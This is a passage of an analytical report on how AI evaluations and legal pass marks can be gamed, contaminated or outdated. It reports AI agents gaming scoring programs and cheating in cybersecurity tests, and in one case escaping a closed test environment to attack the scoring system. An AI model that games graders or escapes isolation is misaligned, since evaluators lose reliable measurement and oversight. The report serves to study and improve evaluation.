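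Errors of that size matter near a pass mark. If an automatic judge missed 5% of unacceptable answers and made no other mistakes, a model that gave acceptable answers 89% of the time would appear to do so about 89.6% of the time. Its chance of passing a single draw would double, from about one in six to one in three. Wrongly rejecting some acceptable answers would lower the apparent rate.

### Revision and enforcement in 2026

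The standard appears to have stayed unchanged through 2026 while the authorities worked on additional rules. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had begun building a safety benchmark to address data leaks and false answers. A notice from China's standards administration, 国家标准委 (2026), listed 29 planned mandatory standards, headed by one on basic security for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. The agent standard will be legally binding, unlike GB/T 45654.

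In September, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) described the change that makes such a standard necessary, which is that AI was moving from "answering questions" to "performing tasks". The 90% mark applies to the content a model generates, so an agent could pass that test and still delete a user's files.

Enforcement seems to have concentrated on matters other than the pass mark. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes a rise in enforcement to rules on labelling AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reported that the authorities had taken down nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months. Removing published content does not penalise a company because its model scored 88%, and regulators may not need such penalties, since they can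 refuse the filing.

### Scores and the behaviour of deployed chatbots

A pass mark of 90% allows one test answer in ten to be unacceptable, but the share in ordinary use could be far lower. The test questions concentrate on risky subjects, whereas users mostly ask about harmless things. The standard also defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing. The chatbot that customers use has extra layers around the model, including keyword checks on what they type, and it may end a conversation after a refusal. The share of unacceptable answers could also be higher than the test suggests on some subjects, particularly if users try to trick the model, because the question banks do not have to include such attempts.

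Outside tests of deployed chatbots are a partial check. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test that put the same questions in simplified Chinese to three Chinese chatbots, including Alibaba's Qwen, from accounts set to New York. All three kept strictly to the government's line, especially on the political system. This suggests that political control works in deployed products as well as in the exam. It does not show that the pass mark is the cause, because the filters, the regulators' own tests and the fear of punishment also push chatbots toward the government's line.

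The standard's text alone shows that developers can game the rule, because they write the questions, may train on them, and can draw new samples until one passes. To show that a Goodhart effect has occurred, a researcher would have to compare the scores companies filed with how their chatbots responded to real users, before and after the rule took effect.

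## Optimising to a test without seeing its answers

A developer can raise a test score without seeing the answers or building a better system. It can enter many versions and report the best one, practise on questions of the same type, or adjust the style of the answers to please whoever marks them. An AI agent may also satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, the public tests that researchers use to compare models. Few of these determine whether a company may sell a product, so developers could be under more pressure to raise their scores in these ways on a test with a legal pass mark.

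### Reporting the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena, run by the company LMArena, is a popular ranking of language models. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength. A model with a 20-point lead over another should win about 53% of their contests, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

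*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and Google had 10.

As with repeated draws under China's standard, more attempts mean more chances of a lucky score, even if the versions are equally good. If the random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points too high on average. If the versions also differ in quality, with the same standard deviation, the best score will be about 28 points above the average, and half of that lead will reflect better quality.

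Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. To test the effect, they entered one Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company that can choose between two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

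The size of the advantage is uncertain. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report the result inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena says they chose the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily, and estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The two sides also disagree about access. LMArena says any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, but Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories.

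LMArena adds that visitors keep voting after a model's release, so the effect of luck on the model's score shrinks over time. A one-off certification test produces no later results to correct the first, so a vendor that passes by luck keeps its certificate.

### Suiting the tastes of the grader

In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick, but a different version had earned its high score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena. In its launch text, Meta credited the score to "an experimental chat version". LMArena later said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes both statements.

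LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the customised version gave longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, which draws on many benchmarks, placed the model 15th of the 101 it was tracking at the time of release, which suggests that the model was respectable even though its LMArena score was misleading.

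Meta had not clearly broken a rule. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had labelled this one as optimised for conversation. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A standard can prevent this substitution by requiring the vendor to submit the version it sells.

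Tuning for the grader is harder to prevent when the vendor sells the tuned version. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions in the style of Chatbot Arena. When they raised the share of leaderboard data from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the models improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model to judge the answers, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The result is still relevant to standards because a certification test could well use fixed questions and an automatic judge.

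### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) uses "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. For example, a developer might have its model practise multiple-choice questions, or choose training data by checking which mixture raises benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) openly describes one such method, which scores documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and, by default, keeps the top tenth of the text.

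Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, allowing for the amount of computation used in training. The newer models scored an average of 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

The researchers then trained all the models further on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests and about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards they found no significant difference between newer and older models. The older models had improved much more from this training, which suggests that the newer ones had already had plenty of similar training.

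The researchers checked this explanation in two ways. First, they gave the practice to only some copies of the older models, which produced a gap like the original one. Second, they changed the format of the questions. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead when the researchers measured which answer the model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The lead appeared when they presented the same answers as multiple-choice options. On MMLU, the lead disappeared when they dropped the multiple-choice format. Memorised answers should help in either format, so practice at multiple choice is the better explanation.

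An effect of this size could easily determine whether a system complies. With a pass mark of 90%, a 7-point gain would take a system from 84% to 91%, although the gain might not reflect any new knowledge.

These models are now old, but more recent work on mathematics has produced similar results. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied a Qwen model and several versions of it that developers had trained further to improve their reasoning. In published results, these versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. The gap almost vanished after Wang and Heckel trained every model on one solved problem, and then on the test questions without the answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often.

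Training on the test's own questions might have inflated the scores. To check, Wang and Heckel trained models on half the questions of one benchmark and tested them on the other half, where they did almost as well. Some of the further training also did more than make models familiar with the test, since models trained on a stronger model's answers kept their lead after all the models had been trained for the test.

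### Agents that satisfy the scoring program

AI agents can use tools such as a web browser, and software usually scores their results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, notes that agents able to write and run code can pass a test in many ways the evaluators did not intend.

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, two of its staff, Hamin and Edelman, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators set it up, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. The definition applies whether or not the agent or its developer meant to deceive anyone. They distinguish "grader gaming", in which the agent satisfies the scoring system without doing the intended task, from cases in which it finds the solution somewhere it shouldn't.

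Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to search the records of earlier evaluations. They found successes produced by grader gaming in at least 0.2% of the records for SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, and at least 4.8% for an internal cybersecurity test. The true rates may be higher, since the search could have missed cases. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss behaviour this infrequent and recommends using AI tools to help review the records.

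Even 4.8% could decide whether an agent reaches a pass mark. An agent that really completed 86% of its tasks and gained another 4.8 points by gaming the grader would score 90.8%, and its developer might not know about the gaming.

Britain's AI Security Institute has since reported a higher rate of cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, used shortcuts, workarounds or actions that the rules prohibited. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. The higher rate does not establish that cheating has become more common, because CAISI used different tasks and counted only successes that resulted from cheating. The results do suggest that if software did the marking, China's planned mandatory standard for agents would need some check on how an agent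 reached its result.

### Evidence that heavily used tests can hold up

Researchers have sometimes found much less damage than one would expect from Goodhart's law. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was the main benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s. Developers tested their programs on the same images for almost a decade and adjusted the programs in response to the scores.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) to see whether the progress was real. They followed the original procedure closely, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period and hiring workers on the same platform to check the labels. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but the programs' ranking hardly changed.

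Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If developers had merely been fitting their programs to the old images, later programs should have gained less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the fall in scores to a statistical bias in how Recht and colleagues had matched the new images to the old. Correcting for it left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

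The other large study used Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. Contestants can submit many entries and see each one's score on a public part of the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of agents that take shortcuts, lists repeated use of the same test as one way information about it can reach a model. Kaggle guards against this by deciding the winner on a private part of the test, whose scores it releases only when the contest ends.

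In 2019, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared public and private scores in 120 of these contests. Each had at least 1,000 entries, and one had more than 35,000. Where contestants had fitted their entries to the public part, the effect on accuracy was typically less than one percentage point. Most of the exceptions had unusual tests, such as one with only 90 public examples and another with data from only seven people.

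These results suggest that repeated use alone does not soon ruin a test. But the Kaggle contestants and ImageNet developers mostly built programs for one task, using data set aside for training, whereas a modern language model learns from a large part of the internet. The contestants also knew that unseen questions would decide the result, so fitting an entry to the public part could lose them the prize. A vendor that only has to pass a test it already knows does not run that risk.

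Later studies of language models are less reassuring, but they do not show a general collapse in scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested models on new problems similar to those in GSM8K. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8%, partly because of leaked questions, but the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that rewording questions changed the models' scores but largely preserved their ranking.

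The losses can also vary widely between models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on questions reworded to refer to things indirectly. The models are now fairly old. Their average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. GPT-4o lost nothing, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6 points, even though Qwen3-235B had the highest original score, 83.3%.

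### Rankings and levels

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who worked on both the Kaggle study and the study of test-task training, argues that the ImageNet era produced reliable rankings of models but not reliable accuracy scores. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), he writes that models usually keep their order on another dataset but not their accuracy, even when the datasets are similar. He therefore considers rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks.

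Some of the programs that Recht and colleagues tested illustrate the difference:

| Program | Accuracy, old test | Accuracy, new test | Rank, old test | Rank, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A buyer choosing between these programs would make much the same choice with either test. A regulator with a pass mark of 70% would not get the same result. Four of the five pass the old test, but only two pass the new one, even though the researchers did their best to copy the old one. Recht and colleagues fitted a line to the scores:

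new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, 70% on the old test corresponds to 57.5% on the new one. If the regulator lowered the pass mark to 57.5%, the same four programs would pass again. Without the comparison, the regulator could not know that 57.5% was the right figure.

A test used with a pass mark must therefore meet a stricter standard than one used for a leaderboard, because if every system gains the same number of points, the ranking stays the same but more systems pass.

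Even rankings are less stable for language models. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, giving all models the same practice changed their positions on GSM8K by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one model moved by 21. Hardt also attributes instability to combining results from numerous tasks, as many rankings now do. Adding a few weak models to such a ranking can change the order at the top.

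*Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) examined how closely different benchmarks agree when ranking models. It used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they agree on as many pairs of models as they disagree on. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, the average tau across 24 benchmarks and 61 models was 0.52, and it rose to 0.76 after every model had been trained for each benchmark. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average about the order of 76% of pairs before the training and 88% after it.

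### When preparation is improvement

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban the practice, and other athletes took it up. The researchers similarly propose giving all language models equal preparation before comparing them.

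Equal preparation is a good way to compare what models could do, but it would be a poor basis for certifying a product. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system gets it as the vendor supplies it, without the extra training an evaluator gave it. Zhang and colleagues accept that testing models directly is useful for judging whether they are ready to deploy.

For a pass mark, whether the gain reaches users matters more than whether the developer was aiming at the test. Suppose a developer trains its chatbot on thousands of dangerous requests, worded in the many ways real people word them, and the chatbot becomes better at recognising such requests in general. The chatbot is then safer, even if the developer cared only about the test. If it instead learns to refuse only requests that resemble the test questions, users gain almost nothing.

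An evaluator can estimate how much of a gain is real by testing the system on the same subjects with questions in a different form. Suppose preparation raises a system's test score from 84% to 91%, and its score on newly written questions in users' own words from 80% to 86%. Most of the gain has carried over, even though the scores on the two sets of questions differ. If the second score stays at 80%, the system has probably only learned the test's format. This comparison requires scores from before and after the preparation, which a vendor may be unwilling to provide.

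Learning a test's format can be useful when the real job uses the same format. Wang and Heckel tested models on a benchmark of clinical cases, in which a model has to diagnose a patient from their history, examination findings and test results. Models without special preparation did badly, but after practising the task they were about as accurate as human doctors. That practice would be a real improvement for a hospital that keeps its records in the same form, but it might be of little benefit to a patient describing symptoms to a chatbot at home.

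## Contamination of test sets

Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers reach a system during its training or while the test is running. It can raise a score without anyone intending it. Developers train language models on text collected in bulk from the internet, which includes published tests. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that several standard benchmarks had accidentally entered the training data, according to *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* in Issues in Science and Technology.

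### How questions and answers reach a system

The simplest form of contamination is a verbatim copy of test questions in the training data. The developers of the language model Olmo 3 publish its training data and filter out the test questions they can find. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) nevertheless reports that at least 49.5% of the questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appear word for word in one of its training datasets. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores, and has since fixed the error.

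Paraphrases and translations keep a question's content but change its wording. Spiesberger and colleagues also searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo's training text for "semantic duplicates", passages worded differently from a test question that still give a model enough information to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a programming test, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. Many of these may not be leaks in the ordinary sense, because MBPP asks for short standard programs that programmers often write for their own purposes, such as one that flattens a nested list.

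Near-copies can also enter through fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on selected material. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on ordinary practice problems. They fine-tuned a second copy on the same problems plus half the questions from six benchmarks, with solutions from a stronger model. The second copy scored 8.8 percentage points higher on average.

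Testing a model that runs on its developer's servers means sending the questions there. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* expresses the belief that developers do not usually train on such questions, but reports holding back some spare problems in case that belief was wrong. Chinese officials test chatbots through accounts that the company supplies, so the company could presumably record their questions.

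Finally, an agent with a web browser may find the answers online during the test, even if its training data contained none of them. Agents can also find answers offline, for example when the project's version history in a software repair test contains the official fix.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) defines contamination more widely, to include training on the documents a question is based on. If a committee writes a secret diagnosis test from published case reports, a model may recognise the cases from its training even if no question has leaked.

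### Why standards are especially exposed

Two laboratories that apply the same standard to the same system should get the same result. The easiest way to ensure this is to publish the questions or name a public dataset, then keep them unchanged so that this year's scores can be compared with last year's. But a public test that stays the same for years is also the kind most likely to leak. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found more leaked answers online for older medical tests than for newer ones, probably because exam-preparation sites and forums had more time to copy them.

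A committee that reviews its standard every five years would keep the same test questions through many generations of models, each trained on a more recent copy of the internet. Checking the test for leaks before approving it would not solve this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that detection methods can find past contamination but cannot certify that a test will stay clean.

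China's generative AI standard contains no test questions, but this gives little protection, because each developer writes its own and may train on them.

### How much a leak adds to a score

Suppose that a system would answer a share *s* of the questions correctly without any leak, that a share *c* of the questions has leaked, and that the system always gets leaked questions right. Its score will be

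score = c + (1 − c)s

If a third of the questions have leaked, and the system answers all of those and 85% of the rest correctly, its score is 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.85) = 0.90, which would just meet a 90% pass mark. The table shows other cases.

| True skill | Score if 10% have leaked | Score if a third have leaked | Score if half have leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 86.5% | 90% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 82% | 86.7% | 90% |
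| 70% | 73% | 80% | 85% |

Contamination raises a system's score by *c*(1 − *s*), where *c* is the leaked share of the test and *s* is the system's true skill, so weaker systems gain more from the same leak. An inspector who knew *c* could calculate the true skill, but outsiders almost never know *c*.

The formula also assumes that the leaked questions are typical of the test. If the system would otherwise get all of them wrong, a 5% leak could raise its score from 85% to 90%. Models do not always memorize leaked questions, however. If a system correctly answers only a share *m* of the leaked questions it would otherwise miss, the gain shrinks to cm(1 − s).

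*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured this effect on 2,048 new programming tasks. Each had four possible answers, and the right one depended on an arbitrary fact that a model could learn only through exposure. Singh trained two copies of each model, gave each copy the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared their accuracy on the same tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The largest gain equals about 14% of the answers the model would otherwise have got wrong, even though the training repeated each record 32 times. With *m* at 14%, a leak of a third of the questions would raise a system's score from 85% to 85.7%.

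Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on text that included up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of competition mathematics. Ten copies or fewer made little difference to the models' accuracy, but around 100 copies raised it almost to the maximum. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

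In Singh's experiment, by contrast, the gains survived rewording. This is probably because Singh's models had to recall only one fact and pick it from a list, whereas those of Schaeffer and colleagues had to reproduce a whole solution. Schaeffer's models were also much smaller, with at most 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 7 billion and 31 billion for Singh's.

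Semantic duplicates can have a large effect even when they are rare. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that such duplicates make up about 4 in 10,000 items in the training data. When they fine-tuned models on data in which that share of items duplicated questions from MuSR, a reasoning test, accuracy on other MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points. The effect varied between tests. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) likewise found that leaks were associated with significantly higher accuracy on two multiple-choice tests, ARC and HellaSwag, but had little effect on MMLU. A committee therefore cannot correct for leaks by subtracting a standard number of points.

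### Answers found during the test

Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied "deep research" agents, which search the web repeatedly before answering. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, their main agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. They estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4% across six medical tests. This estimate is rough because it comes from comparing questions with and without leaked answers, which may differ in difficulty.

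They also gave Google's Gemini Deep Research 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on the US medical licensing exam. For 60 of them, the agent visited a page containing both the question and the answer. But it scored 97% without web access and 99% with it, so the leaks can have added little. The formula gives 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.97) = 98.8%, almost exactly the score with web access. An agent with a true skill of 75% could have scored 90% with the same leak.

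Disconnecting the agent from the internet prevents this kind of leak, but a test of web searching requires the connection. BrowseComp, for instance, tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. In 2026 Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp results for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved check identified 11 cases in which a team of Claude agents had reached the answer in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those 11 problems again. Claude still solved eight of them, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

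That correction is far too small to matter for most pass marks, but it was possible only because Anthropic had a record of the agents' searches and chose to examine it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that commercial research agents usually show outsiders only a summary and a list of sources.

Isolation can also fail. Angulo and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and broke into another organisation's systems. OpenAI, which ran the test with safety settings deliberately relaxed, at first said that the models had accessed the answers, but an independent investigation concluded that the attack targeted the scoring system.

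### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software repair tasks from public code projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed each task, and developers soon began reporting their new models' scores on it. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped using the test.

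One reason was contamination, which OpenAI tested for by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three models reproduced the official fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks, and Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number. GPT-5 had the solutions and might have given them away, so OpenAI used another model to check for this. The results are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the test, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this had added to their scores.

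The other reason was faulty marking. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that an older model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned. Leaks help more on tasks like these, since a model that has seen the official fix knows the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These are 6.2% of the test, enough to raise a system's score from 84% to just over 90%, although OpenAI did not show that leaks explained all 31.

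OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of leaks. It has since withdrawn that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken. A standards committee that followed OpenAI's advice would have had to change tests twice in 2026.

### Searching for copies and markers

Developers can search their training data for passages that overlap with test questions. OpenAI looked for matching runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and of 50 characters for GPT-4. Spiesberger and colleagues tried these filters and several others on the semantic duplicates they found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. Translated questions can also escape such filters because their wording differs from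 the original.

Outsiders rarely have a model's training data, so they may search the web for test questions instead. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* searched for 513 MMLU questions and flagged 13.8% as contaminated because the results contained much of the question's wording and the correct answer. But a question can be online without being in a model's training data, and the reverse is also possible.

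Contamination would be easier to assess if developers reported what they had checked. Angulo and colleagues had two people read 38 documents, including developers' reports on their models, papers introducing benchmarks and outside evaluations. Only 5% fully described precautions against direct copies of the test. This figure is approximate because the two readers often disagreed on how to classify a document.

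The publisher of a test can also put a "canary" in every file, a unique string that developers can use to filter the files out of their training data. If a model can complete the string, it was probably trained on at least one of the files. OpenAI recommends strict use of canaries, but they protect only the copies that contain them. Somebody who discusses a single question on a forum will probably leave the canary out, and a developer who wants to train on the test can delete it.

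### Testing a model's memory

The order of the questions in a test file is often arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should assign the published order no higher probability than any other. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) bases a statistical test on this, comparing the probability the model gives to the file in its published order with the probabilities of shuffled versions. Without contamination, the chance that the published order is more probable than all of 99 random shuffles is 1 in 100. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used this method on several small open models and found signs of contamination in all but one.

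The method does not work if the model saw the questions separately or in a different order. It also needs the model's probabilities, which major providers increasingly withhold, according to *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces an alternative that uses only the model's output. This test checks whether showing the model similar passages from the same dataset helps it predict the next word. The passages tend to help less if the model has already memorised the text.

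On 11 open models with known training data, this method scored 0.95 at separating datasets that were in the training data from those that were not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did not give clear results for five commercial models. Two Claude models mostly replied as chat assistants instead of continuing the text, and results for the other three differed little between text that was probably in their training data and text from 2026.

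Continuing with normal training can also hide evidence of a leak, even if the developer doesn't intend it to. Wang, Li and colleagues tried ten detection methods on their contaminated Qwen model. The best could initially tell a leaked question from an unleaked one about 89% of the time. After a short period of reinforcement learning, in which the model practised problems and received rewards for correct answers, the methods became less accurate, although much of the score increase from the leak remained. When the researchers instead added the leaked questions at the end of a reasoning model's training, most methods did little better than chance.

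### Comparing old and new questions

An evaluator can compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Much lower scores on the later questions suggest that the model had seen the earlier ones. But the later questions may be harder or cover different subjects, and developers do not always disclose the cutoff. If a standard uses a fixed test, the method stops working once every new model has a cutoff later than the test's publication, because the test has no later questions to compare.

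The alternative is to write a new test whose questions match the old ones as closely as possible. The best-known example is GSM1k, from *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. It has 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, the school mathematics test, all written by people without help from a language model. The researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K. When other people tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

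Some models scored up to 8% lower on the twin than on GSM8K. The losses tended to be larger for models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, which suggests that these models had partly memorised it. However, the correlation was only 0.36, and there were clear exceptions. The public training data of the Llemma models contained a few GSM8K problems, yet these models did almost as well on the twin as on GSM8K. Another model had one of the largest gaps but showed little sign of having memorised the questions. Its developers may have trained it on similar material or picked the version that did best on GSM8K, either of which can raise a score without a leak of the test questions.

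A twin test, which compares a model's scores on a benchmark with its scores on new questions in the same style, can also miss contamination. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo on copies or paraphrases of half the MuSR questions, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half left out of training, but stayed flat on a related test. Accuracy would probably have risen by a similar amount on new questions in the style of MuSR, so a twin test would have found no gap.

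Writing a matching test set also takes a lot of work. GSM1k required 2,108 draft problems to produce 1,205 usable ones. The GSM1k paper promised that the set would be published by June 2025 at the latest, after which newer models could learn from it too.

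## Pass marks overtaken by capability growth

A pass mark can go out of date even if nobody games the test and no question leaks, because systems keep changing while the standard stays the same. This can happen in three ways:

- Every system clears the mark. Only the best chatbots may reach 90% in the first year, but a few years later all of them do. The test still measures the right thing but no longer excludes anybody.
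- The metric stops tracking the goal. Suppose a standard counts spelling mistakes in machine-translated medicine leaflets, because systems that spell badly also tend to get the doses wrong. Once every system spells perfectly, the count says nothing about the doses.
- Systems acquire functions that the test never covered. A company may certify a chatbot on its answers and later let it send emails or spend money. China's 90% mark has this problem now that chatbots are turning into agents.

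Raising a pass mark helps only when every system clears it, and it does not change what the test measures. For example, a stricter limit on spelling mistakes would not catch a wrong dose, and requiring a higher score on answers would not make an agent's purchases safer.

### Growth during a revision cycle

If a capability doubles at a steady rate, its growth between two versions of a standard is

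growth = 2^(cycle length ÷ doubling time)

The best-known doubling time comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. It gives an AI agent a large set of tasks and estimates the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The doubling time is 196.5 days when measured from 2019 and about 89 days when measured from 2024.

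| Time between versions | Growth, doubling every 196.5 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months (China's standard) | 4.5 times | 10 times | 28 times |
| 18 months (a fast ISO project) | 7 times | 18 times | 71 times |
| 36 months (a slow ISO project) | 48 times | 330 times | 5,100 times |
| 5 years (the longest gap between reviews) | 630 times | 16,000 times | 1.5 million times |

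The five-year figures are too sensitive to the doubling time to serve as forecasts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if a doubling time of 131 days were off by up to 10% in either direction, five-year growth would be between 6,500 and 46,000 times. A committee can conclude that systems will change a great deal before the review, but it can't use these figures to predict how much.

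Growth in task length does not translate directly into a test score, but a simple model gives a rough estimate. Suppose a standard tests agents on tasks that take a person one hour, the best agent succeeds on 50% of them, and the odds of success double whenever METR's measure doubles. The agent would reach 90% after 3.2 doublings, or about 14 months, and 99% after a little over 28 months. If a committee chose a 90% pass mark at the start of an 18-month project, the best agent would therefore be able to pass before the standard was published. The mark might still exclude weaker agents for some time.

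Real scores may rise less smoothly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a measured task length of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A few tasks that a system keeps failing could hold its score below 90% for longer than the model implies.

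### Why task length is only a stand-in

No standard described so far sets a pass mark for task length. Standards are more likely to limit harmful answers, wrong diagnoses or false matches, and performance on these need not improve at the same rate. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear success criteria that software can check. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with different task lengths. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

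The measure also uses a 50% success rate, while a safety standard may need 99%. METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability but does not report a 99% figure, because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

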